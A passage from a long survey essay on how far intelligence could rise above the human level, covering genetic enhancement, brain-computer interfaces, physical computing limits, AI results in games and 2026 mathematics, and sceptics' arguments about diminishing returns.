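The physicist Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, made a much larger estimate in 2014. He suggested a person with the favourable version of every relevant genetic variant might be about 100 standard deviations above average. That would be more than 1,000 IQ points, though he doubted the scale has any meaning at that level.

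A simple model shows where such a number comes from. Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence equally, and that at each one the favourable and unfavourable versions are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each place, so a person's genes are like 20,000 coin tosses, with heads for each favourable version. The average person gets 10,000 heads, with a standard deviation of about 71. A person with all heads would be 10,000 above average, or 141 genetic standard deviations. If genes account for half the variance in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is worth 10.6 points, so this person would be about 1,500 points above average, or 100 standard deviations of IQ.

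People cluster around the average because the effects of thousands of favourable and unfavourable gene versions nearly cancel. Nobody who has ever lived comes near the extreme, so the range of existing people doesn't show what their genes could produce in other combinations. This is the sound part of Hsu's argument, and it doesn't depend on the exact number. However, selection should already have made many favourable versions common, which leaves less to gain. If they make up 90% of all copies instead of half, the same calculation gives about 500 points.

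The model adds up the effects of variants, assuming that each one's effect doesn't depend on the others. That works well for predicting differences among existing people, who are all close to the average on this scale, but it may fail far from the average. Two variants that each help by making some type of brain cell more active could be harmful together, just as a second dose of a stimulant can undo the benefit of the first. If some property of the brain has a best level, effects that look additive below that level will reverse above it.

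Animal breeding provides the best evidence both for and against the idea that selection could raise intelligence far beyond the human range. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a strain of chickens preserved from 1957 alongside a commercial strain from 2005, on the same feed. At eight weeks the older birds weighed about 0.9 kg and the newer ones 4.2 kg. Breeders had pushed weight far outside its original range by adding up small genetic effects, and non-additive effects had not stopped them. But modern broilers are prone to lameness and heart failure. Breeding heavier chickens is also much simpler than breeding more intelligent people, because breeders can weigh every bird, whereas no test can measure an IQ of 300.

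So far there is little evidence that modest selection for intelligence would harm health. Among more than 5,000 American children of European ancestry, those with higher Herasight scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and fewer psychotic-like experiences, and they did not have more autistic traits. But these children are all in the ordinary range, where a variant that slightly overexcites the brain might do no damage.

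Gusev also points out that in the UK Biobank, variants that raised a person's own test score tended to have the opposite association when present in the parents, with a correlation of −0.59. Gusev suspects hidden bias in the data rather than a real reversal between generations. Comparing siblings removes much of the problem for a single round of selection, but over many rounds parents would be relying on effects that geneticists cannot yet explain.

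### Repeated selection and gene editing

Couples could select embryos in every generation, and the gains would mostly add up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos for ten generations would add less than 130 IQ points in total, because each round leaves less useful variation to choose from. That would take about 250 years. They expected the effects in the first fifty years might be significant but probably not drastic.

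They thought a faster method, iterated embryo selection, could produce much larger changes. *Iterated embryo selection* traces the method's present form to Carl Shulman in 2009. Technicians would choose the best embryos from a large set, take stem cells from them, and grow those cells into eggs and sperm. They would then combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos, and repeat. No child would be born until the last round. If each cycle took six months, ten generations would fit into five years.

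The main obstacle is growing the eggs and sperm. Japanese researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but human cells take longer to mature and have proved harder to guide. Errors introduced in the dish could also accumulate from one cycle to the next. Genetic scores would become less accurate too, because they rely mostly on marker variants that sit near the variants affecting intelligence. Each time a cell makes eggs or sperm it shuffles its DNA, so several cycles would separate some markers from the variants they stood for. Researchers could correct for this only by measuring the intelligence of people with the new combinations, who would have to grow up first.

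Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly instead of relying on chance to produce a good embryo. In the coin-toss model, changing one copy from unfavourable to favourable adds 0.15 IQ points. Fifty such changes would match the best that embryo selection offers in 2026, and a thousand would add 150 points if the effects really were additive.

Editing, however, requires changing the variants that cause a trait, and nobody has a reliable list of these for intelligence. *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, also by Gusev, explains that polygenic scores mix causal variants with others that are only associated with the trait. This matters little for embryo selection, because an associated variant is usually inherited together with the causal one near it, but editing only the associated variant would have no effect. Editing tools also sometimes cut in the wrong place or change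 only some of an embryo's cells, and the risk grows with the number of edits. Human data will arrive slowly because many countries ban starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who produced the first gene-edited children in 2018 by altering a single gene, to three years in prison.

### Connecting brains to computers

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it, usually through electrodes. Vinge listed close links of this kind as one of four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Supporters think slow typing and speech hold people back, and hope a direct connection would let people and machines think together.

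In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology measured how much information human behaviour carries. A good typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, or one yes-or-no choice, so typing conveys about 10 bits per second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfold, playing fast computer games and memorising shuffled cards all have rates within roughly a factor of two of this. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits per second.

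Tasks that depend less on the fingers are not much faster, so the fingers are not the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister place the limit inside the brain, which seems able to follow only one train of thought at a time, though they admit that nobody knows why. If they are right, a faster connection between a brain and a computer would convey no more thought than speech or typing does. Bostrom argued in 2014 that getting data into the brain is not the difficulty either, because the eye already delivers about ten million bits per second. The difficulty is making sense of the data.

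Results with patients are consistent with this. Nicholas Card, Sergey Stavisky and colleagues (2024) implanted electrodes in a man whom motor neurone disease had left almost unable to speak intelligibly. A computer turned his attempts at speech into text with 97% accuracy at about 32 words a minute, a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation. That year the company Neuralink reported that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits per second, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. These are remarkable achievements for people who cannot move, but they bring a patient up towards the normal level, and there is no evidence yet that an implant would take a healthy person past it.

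Critics dispute the figure of 10 bits per second. It covers deliberate choices but leaves out most of the fine control of muscles and balance, which carries far more information. An implant might also do some of the brain's work instead of carrying messages. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, while epilepsy patients remembered pictures. When they played similar patterns back through the electrodes, recall improved by about a third. The patients started with damaged memories, and healthy memory may already be close to its best balance, but this kind of device at least acts on the bottleneck itself.

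A slow connection may not matter much for working with AI. Ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024, and a person can start an enormous amount of work by giving a very capable assistant a one-sentence instruction. The extra intelligence in such a partnership comes from the machine, and the person can use nearly all of it through a keyboard, but their own contribution to the thinking does not grow.

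### How large the gains could be, and how soon

Genetics offers the largest possible gains. Nothing in the biology suggests that anyone has yet been born with the best mind human genes could build, and gains of 100 IQ points or more seem possible through repeated selection or large-scale editing. This assumes that additive effects continue well beyond the observed range and that side effects stay manageable. Expecting Hsu's 1,000 points would be rash, but a population in which many people matched the best scientists in history would already be very different from today's.

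These gains would come slowly. If couples' descendants gained 7 IQ points in every generation, with 28 years between generations, their average would rise by 2.5 points a decade. That is slightly slower than the three points a decade that Hanson pointed to, which happened without genetic intervention. Iterated selection or editing could compress many steps into one, but the resulting child would still need about twenty years to grow up and several more to learn a science. A laboratory that began five years of selection in 2030 would not produce its first trained researchers until about 2060.

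Each round of an enhancement loop would repeat that delay. If enhanced scientists designed a better method, its results would take another two decades to mature, and a developer that trained a new AI model every three months could complete eighty rounds in that time. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) argues that embryo editing tightens the feedback between cultural and biological evolution. Editing would shorten that feedback from thousands of years, but only to a couple of decades. Adults can use drugs and implants without this wait, but nobody has yet shown that either makes an able, healthy adult much more intelligent.

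## How much room there is above the human level (2012–2026)

A machine does not share the limits that energy, wiring and birth place on the human brain, but it has limits of its own. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which an intelligence explosion might level off:

- Intelligence itself may have a maximum, which even a perfect reasoner could not pass.
- Any real system has a limited amount of matter and energy, and there is a best that anything could do with it.
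- The hardware may fall short of what physics allows, for example if silicon chips can never come close.
- The type of algorithm may fall short, for example if the best possible neural network is much worse than the best possible program.
- The training data may lack the information that some skills require.
- The AI that starts the process may have a weakness that stops it before any of these.

An explosion ends at the lowest ceiling in its way, so two explosions that start from different systems could end at very different levels.

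### The highest possible score

Speeding up a mind does not necessarily make it more intelligent. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separated speed from intelligence with a thought experiment about software people in a simulated world. If the computer runs both the people and their world a thousand times faster, the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. If it speeds up only the people, they have more time to think about each thing they observe, so they should make better decisions. But they receive no extra information in that time, and there is probably a limit to how much anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

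If intelligence is more than speed, it may have a maximum. Hutter had earlier devised a formal measure of intelligence with Shane Legg, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Every agent scores between 0 and 1, and the highest score belongs to an ideal agent that Hutter calls AIXI. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It would need infinite computation, so no computer can run it, but real systems could get closer and closer to it.

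Hutter notes that, at face value, a maximum level of intelligence makes an intelligence explosion impossible. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, for example, a player who knew the perfect strategy could not become more intelligent, however fast its computer. But the room left near a maximum depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose a chess program's score *I* rises towards 1, which means perfect play. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), the same program scores 10 when *I* is 0.9 and 1,000 when *I* is 0.999, and its score goes to infinity as play becomes perfect.

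Hutter finds the first scale more natural for chess, since a program at 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one. The second scale can matter more in practical work. Ord compares a system's percentage of correct answers with the average time between its failures. Going from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point but cuts errors from one in 100 tasks to one in 10,000, so only the more accurate system could do a long job without supervision.

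Hutter doubts that humans are near the maximum but says he can't rule it out. Although his measure has a highest score, nobody can say how far below it people are, because which tasks count as simple depends on the programming language that describes them. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that, in a suitably chosen language, an ordinary program can score almost as high as AIXI.

### What physics allows

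Any particular computer also has a limit on how well it can do on a given test, because its fixed memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must do as well as any of the others. This doesn't show how good the best program is. Even a 1,000-bit memory can hold about 10³⁰¹ programs, far too many to try.

Physics gives more definite numbers, and Bostrom's 2014 book used them to compare neurons with electronics. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and light is 2.5 million times faster. Signal speed also limits a system's size. If any two parts must exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a system wired with nerve fibres can be at most 60 cm across, while one that uses light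 could be 1,500 km across.

The brain does a huge amount of work in each slow cycle, because its about 86 billion neurons work at once, each with thousands of connections. So these ratios don't mean that a machine could think ten million times faster than a person. Hutter cites estimates that the brain does 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations (additions or multiplications) a second. These estimates come from counting neurons and their connections, scaling up simulations of small parts of the brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles hearing. The true figure could be outside this range, because nobody knows how much of the brain's fine detail matters for thinking.

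The brain can be compared with a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = *k*T ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would pay for

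20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that each operation on 8-bit numbers requires about ten bit erasures. Combining two such numbers into one erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. A 20-watt machine at Landauer's limit could then do about 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is 70,000 to 700,000 times the estimates for the brain. The best chips of early 2025 did about 10¹³ operations per joule, or 2 × 10¹⁴ a second on 20 watts, which made them 5 to 50 times less efficient than the brain.

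Landauer's limit applies only to computation that erases information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy.

In 2000, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a speed limit that applies to every kind of computer. A theorem of quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/(πħ) elementary steps a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A one-kilogram laptop with all its mass converted to usable energy would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could do about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second, but it would be a fireball at more than half a billion degrees. The limit means that a finite machine can't have infinite computing power, which rules out a literal singularity in computing speed. But it is at least 10³⁴ times the brain's estimated rate, too high to affect practical plans.

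### The distance to practical limits

Forethought estimated how far AI developers could go before reaching "effective" limits, meaning limits that technology might realistically approach. It measured the distance in effective compute, ignored regulation and other human obstacles, and called the work a rough research note.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room to grow |
|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² times (range 10⁹ to 10¹⁵) |
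| Chip technology | 200 times with the current type of chip, about 10⁶ times in all |
| Chip production | 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth, 10¹⁴ times with all the sun's output |

The software estimate starts from the computation a human brain does while learning. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain does about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years. Forethought assumed that training the first AI to match top human experts would take 10²⁹ operations, so software could become 100,000 times more efficient just by matching the brain. It then multiplied this by a further 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for gains beyond the brain's efficiency. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and their brains evolved by blind search under tight biological constraints, so a well-designed learner with better material should need far less computation.

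The first part of this estimate is stronger than the second, which is a judgement about a kind of learner that nobody has built. Brains show that learning is possible with the amount of computation in the first part. But that part assumes that an operation on a chip accomplishes as much as an operation in a brain. It also leaves out the computation evolution used to produce the structure babies are born with, which engineers might have to rediscover.

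The chip figure compares the chips of early 2025 with Landauer's limit, at which chips would be about three million times more energy-efficient. For production, Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and could use a hundred times more. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures, and collectors in space could supply a billion times more than that. Growth beyond that would be slow. Ord points out that the sun is one of 200 billion stars in the galaxy, but that expanding to others could add resources no faster than the cube of time.

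Software alone therefore gives a factor of 10¹², and software and chip technology together give 10¹⁸. Adding chip production raises the total to 10²³, or 10³² with all the sun's energy. To translate this into ability, Davidson and colleagues used a rule of thumb from OpenAI's language models. Each thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly one step like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, and GPT-4, two steps later, passed professional exams. By this rule, there is room for about four more steps from software, two from chip technology, and two to five from chip production.

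The rule is based on very few steps and might fail long before the tenth. Progress could also stop well short of the limits. Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible, and in one of them a rapid software explosion slows down after a gain of about a thousandfold.

### Where current methods could stall

Hutter notes that many AI algorithms improve with extra computing time but then settle below the best possible result, especially when they have to learn about a complicated world. For example, in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a neural network with a single layer of adjustable connections can't tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding a second layer removes this limit.

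Nobody has proved a comparable ceiling for the networks of 2026, but Ord suggests that the way developers train them may impose one. Much recent progress has come from systems practising on problems whose answers a program can check. In work that no program can check, such as judging a novel or advising on a career, performance may level off even with unlimited effective compute. The training data may also lack what experts never write down, such as how dough should feel or who really makes the decisions in an office.

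Improvement could stop even sooner if the loop changes only part of the system. In Ord's example, an AI model keeps redesigning its "scaffold", the tools and instructions that turn it into a working agent. This might bring some gains, but Ord doubts they would last long if the model itself never changed.

People who expect superintelligence also allow for such a stall. *But won’t we run out of data*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that AI techniques might still "hit some sort of wall" first.

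### Limits set by the task

Some tasks have a best possible result. In 2007, after calculations that had begun in 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, probably the best human player ever, lost fewer than ten games in about 45 years of competition. The best human was therefore already close to the ceiling, and a superintelligence would gain little by being cleverer. In Connect Four, the player who moves first can always win, so a perfect player who moves second still loses to another perfect player. Ord has this sort of unbalanced game in mind when he says that an optimal reasoner could be beaten.

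Prediction is also limited in chaotic systems such as the weather, where small errors in measuring the present grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every day and a half, measuring ten times more accurately adds only five days of useful forecast, and measuring a thousand times more accurately adds fifteen. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) used computer models to estimate that even nearly perfect measurements would allow day-to-day forecasts only about two weeks ahead in the middle latitudes, since errors in the smallest weather patterns grow fastest. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead from an AI weather model, but only by using later observations to adjust its starting conditions. The limit may therefore be longer than two weeks, but greater intelligence alone could not supply the missing measurements.

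For some problems, the computation needed grows too fast for any machine. A search through every subset of *n* items has 2ⁿ cases, so each extra item doubles the work. Forethought's largest figure, 10³² times more effective compute, would allow only 106 more items. A cleverer method can often avoid such a search. David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points in 2006 and proved it was the shortest, although the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. But some problems have no general shortcut. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that computing perfect play in a version of chess extended to larger boards takes time that grows exponentially with board size. Such a theorem covers the hardest cases and leaves open how well a clever player can do in ordinary ones.

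Other facts have to be observed. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus, and a laboratory can mix samples and test the mixture. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If the laboratory instead tests half of them together, then half of whichever group contains the virus, and so on, it finds the infected sample in at most ten tests. No strategy can guarantee success in nine, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. A more intelligent experimenter can avoid 98% of the tests here, but not all of them.

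### How far machines passed people at games

People have played the board game Go for more than 2,500 years. It has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and Hutter thinks the universe probably doesn't contain enough matter to build a perfect player. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, trained partly on human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Until then, people could believe that the best professionals were close to perfect.

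Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After forty days its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for that version. Every 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a lead of 1,446 points means odds of about 4,000 to 1. Ord notes that the same progress looks linear in Elo points and exponential in odds. On either scale, the best human players were still well below what was possible, even after centuries of accumulated skill.

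People had also been playing Go less well than they could. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the players' decisions changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo gave them stronger play to study.

AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, applied the same method to chess. It overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips. In a match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected that Stockfish had played with unfavourable settings, but AlphaZero also won a fairer match of 1,000 games, with 155 wins and 6 losses. In the first match it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so its advantage came from better judgement rather than faster search. The many draws suggest that chess programs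 were already closer to a ceiling than Go programs, since two perfect chess players would probably draw every game.

Games are unusually favourable to machines because the rules are fixed and the score is clear, so a program can produce all its own training data. AlphaZero's success shows that machines can exceed the human level in such tasks, but not how far they could go in tasks without a score.

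### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Mathematics is also easy to check, because a computer can verify every step of a suitably written proof. But people have put far more effort into it than into any game, and success often requires new ideas.

One result from 2026 gives both a limit and how far people had been from it. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (square grids of numbers) takes about *n*³ multiplications by the school method. Better methods need a smaller power of *n*, and the smallest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It must be at least 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) traces the history that the table summarises. The table's last column leaves out constant factors, which can be very large for the advanced methods.

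| Method | Exponent | Approximate operations when *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best human result by 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI's models, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| What many researchers had hoped for | 2 | 0.1 billion |

Human researchers had lowered the record exponent for matrix multiplication by only 0.005 in more than thirty years, from about 2.376 in the late 1980s. OpenAI released its method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2, and human researchers soon found their own proofs. By the end of the month, Shpilka (2026) had also written an account for specialists, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

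On November 24, OpenAI's models proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, someone could use it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate theorem shows that such networks can't shrink below a certain size, so no such algorithm exists. A formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, covers this result.

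The best human method had already lowered the exponent 84% of the way from 3 to 2.25. For tables with a million rows, the remaining gap amounts to a factor of about five, and Maier expects no change to practical computing. In this case AI went beyond what people had managed in decades, but it soon reached a ceiling not far above them, because no amount of intelligence can lower the exponent below 2.25.

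In October OpenAI's models found a faster way to split a signal into its frequencies than many experts had thought possible. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. The new method lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, does not expect anyone to use it soon, but thinks that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind such results would eventually find practical uses for some of them. In November the models lowered the power to one half and proved that, in the standard model of such calculations, it can go no lower.

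These results were among many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's Claude models. Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by luck, made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

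The machines still failed on most problems. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it obtained results on 372 of them, and 63% of those results were full solutions, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems. Each result took roughly three hours of computing and cost perhaps $100 to $1,000. Some of the unsolved problems may be far harder, and others may have no proof.

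The famous problems are the strongest evidence of room above the human level. A minor problem may stay open because few people have tried it, but generations of first-rate mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis. Human mathematics as practiced, with limited experts and hours, was clearly far below the ceiling. It is less clear that the machines think in ways people could not. Hutter's distinction applies here, because a system that combines known ideas very quickly in thousands of parallel attempts might solve a problem that people would have solved in another century. The AI systems had also learned from existing human mathematics.

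### Uneven ability

The systems that solved these problems still made elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The tasks included counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions of a question correctly, four times each, the same five averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. In another 8%, the model missed a changed detail and answered a familiar version of the question instead, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition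 had been changed.

More thinking time did little to reduce the visual errors. When the researchers lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its reliability score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 98% to 55%, but its score on visual tasks fell only from 70% to 67%. More reasoning can't recover visual information that a model has missed, so a system can reach a limit in one ability while another is still improving.

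Individual human testers scored 91% on a single try, lower than the best models, so these results don't show that people are better overall. The comparison is unfair to both sides, because the researchers chose questions that had made some model fail and then dropped those that too many people got wrong. But people and models clearly found different things hard. Before those questions were dropped, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects was one of people's best categories and one of the models' worst.

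The weaknesses are also shrinking quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 50% to 74% on the strict standard between versions 5.1 and 5.2, so the errors look more like problems developers have yet to fix than a permanent limit. Until the errors disappear, a machine could be far better than every mathematician and still fall short of superintelligence. They limit what it can do alone, because a long task can fail at its weakest step.

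### Which ceilings are proved

The proved ceilings are either very far above the human level or apply only to narrow tasks. A highest score on Hutter's measure and a best program for any given computer exist, but the theorems that prove this don't establish how far people are below either one. Landauer's limit would allow a computer using as much power as the brain to run at tens of thousands of times the brain's estimated rate or more, and a reversible computer could avoid the limit. The theorems about checkers and matrix multiplication are exact, but each covers one task.

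Forethought's distances and the two-week horizon for weather are estimates. The software figure alone spans a factor of a million, from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, and it measures computation rather than intelligence. Even the low end would leave a great deal of room if ability kept rising with effective compute.

An intelligence explosion would probably first run into limits on neural networks, on training data and on the AI that starts the process, but those limits are still guesswork. AI results in games and mathematics make it very unlikely that the human level is a general ceiling on thinking. They are much weaker evidence against progress stalling somewhat above that level, especially in work where nobody can quickly check the answer.

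## Sceptics on diminishing returns, and the problem of measuring intelligence (2017–2026)

Even if the limit of intelligence is far above the human level, progress towards it could be slow. Many sceptics accept that machines may surpass people and dispute only how fast and how far. They argue that each improvement is harder to make than the last, and they point to science, where steady progress seems to require ever more effort. Testing this argument requires a measure of progress, and whether progress looks steady or explosive can depend on the measure chosen.

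### Chollet on brains and civilisation

François Chollet, a software engineer who created a popular library for building neural networks, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. Yudkowsky answered it point by point a few days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

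Chollet argued that intelligence makes sense only in a particular situation. An octopus's brain suits the way an octopus lives, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days. He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. He concluded that a stronger brain with the same body, upbringing and surroundings would achieve little more.

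The theorem is correct, but most of the problems it averages over have no pattern, and the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky's example is predicting tosses of a coin that may be biased. One program always puts the chance of heads at 73%. Another uses Laplace's rule, which puts it at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, or 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin really lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule soon does almost as well as the fixed guess, and it does far better on most other coins. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, its estimate approaches one-third, while a person soon predicts every toss. So one problem-solver can be more general than another in the real world, even if neither could beat chance in a world without patterns.

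Chollet was more convincing when he argued, as Hanson had, that most human ability lies in civilisation. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no writing and little to think about, and people with exceptional IQs today rarely solve major problems or gain great power. Civilisation builds AI, he wrote, and a single AI could not build its successor alone, just as a single person could not. He concluded that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI.

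Yudkowsky replied that differences among people are too small to show what a very different mind could do. No human could reinvent Go alone and then beat the champions, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. He also doubted that groups add up their members' abilities efficiently. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people at chess who chose their moves together online, with advice from four strong players. On the bottleneck, he imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but had ordinary computers, and guessed that progress would be about 50 times faster. Even if that number is wrong, it is hard to believe that progress would not speed up at all.

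In 2026, AI systems settled problems that the whole mathematical profession had failed to settle for generations. This supports Yudkowsky here but doesn't refute Chollet's broader point, since the systems had learned from mathematicians' writings.

### Does science advance in a straight line?

Chollet also pointed out that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. Investors reinvest their profits, empires use conquered land to conquer more, and science produces computers that help scientists. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, a clip from a podcast interview, he says that science consumes exponentially more resources but its output grows only linearly. He compares it to a vehicle whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates, until air resistance holds it to a top speed. In science, the resistance comes from more colleagues to coordinate with, more to learn before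 starting, and more expensive experiments once the cheap ones are done. He calls this an intuition rather than a proof.

Chollet's evidence includes a 2018 study by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and choose the more important. The scientists did not rate recent discoveries as clearly more important, though the number of scientists had grown enormously. But the Nobel committees award about the same number of prizes each year, so this method can't show whether important discoveries have become more common. Chollet also suggests that society adjusts its spending on science to keep progress steady. If so, we can infer little from steady progress about what would happen if research effort suddenly grew much faster.

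Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had recently been advancing at a steady pace, but blamed this on badly run institutions. He rejected Chollet's wider claim that no complex system grows exponentially, pointing out that the world economy has done so for a long time.

Part of the economy's growth comes from having more workers and machines. Economists attribute the rest to total factor productivity, and here the evidence favours Chollet. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that across countries and periods this productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not equal percentages. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same conclusion for the United States and find that professional forecasts also fit this pattern. However, Philippon finds that the size of the yearly increase changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930,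 so steady increases over the past century don't rule out a change of pace when a new technology arrives.

### Thorstad and the rising cost of ideas

Thorstad disputes the strong claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even doubling every two years might be too slow to qualify, since a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. He argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, because fast growth often ends early. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but the actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

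Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. The best-known evidence for this comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues divide the percentage growth in some measure of progress by the number of researchers working on it, and call the result research productivity. One of their main examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, summarises their main results but disputes their interpretation.

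| | Progress | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | density doubled every two years | 18-fold |
| US crops, 1969–2009 | yields rose about 1.5% a year | 6-fold to 24-fold |
| US economy since the 1930s | productivity growth slowed | 20-fold |

Thorstad adds that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Some of that fall has causes other than a scarcity of ideas, such as stricter safety rules and competition from older drugs that still work. But he makes the important general point that ideas are scarce because of the problem, not the people working on it. AI systems doing the research would face the same scarcity, even if they never forgot anything and could read every paper.

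The fall in research productivity depends partly on measuring progress in percentages. In *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft, DeLong (2017) saw no reason for surprise that a recent doubling of chip density took far more researchers than one in the 1970s, because by his figure chips had become about 32 million times as dense. From 1971 to 2014, density rose about 3-million-fold and the percentage gain per researcher fell 18-fold, so the density added per researcher in each two-year period rose about 165,000-fold.

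For productivity in the whole economy, however, the puzzle remains even when growth is measured in absolute amounts rather than percentages. The blogger himaginary (2022), in *Additive Growth*, quotes Philippon's own caution that more researchers should speed up linear growth too. If twenty times as many people produce the same yearly gain, each contributes a twentieth as much.

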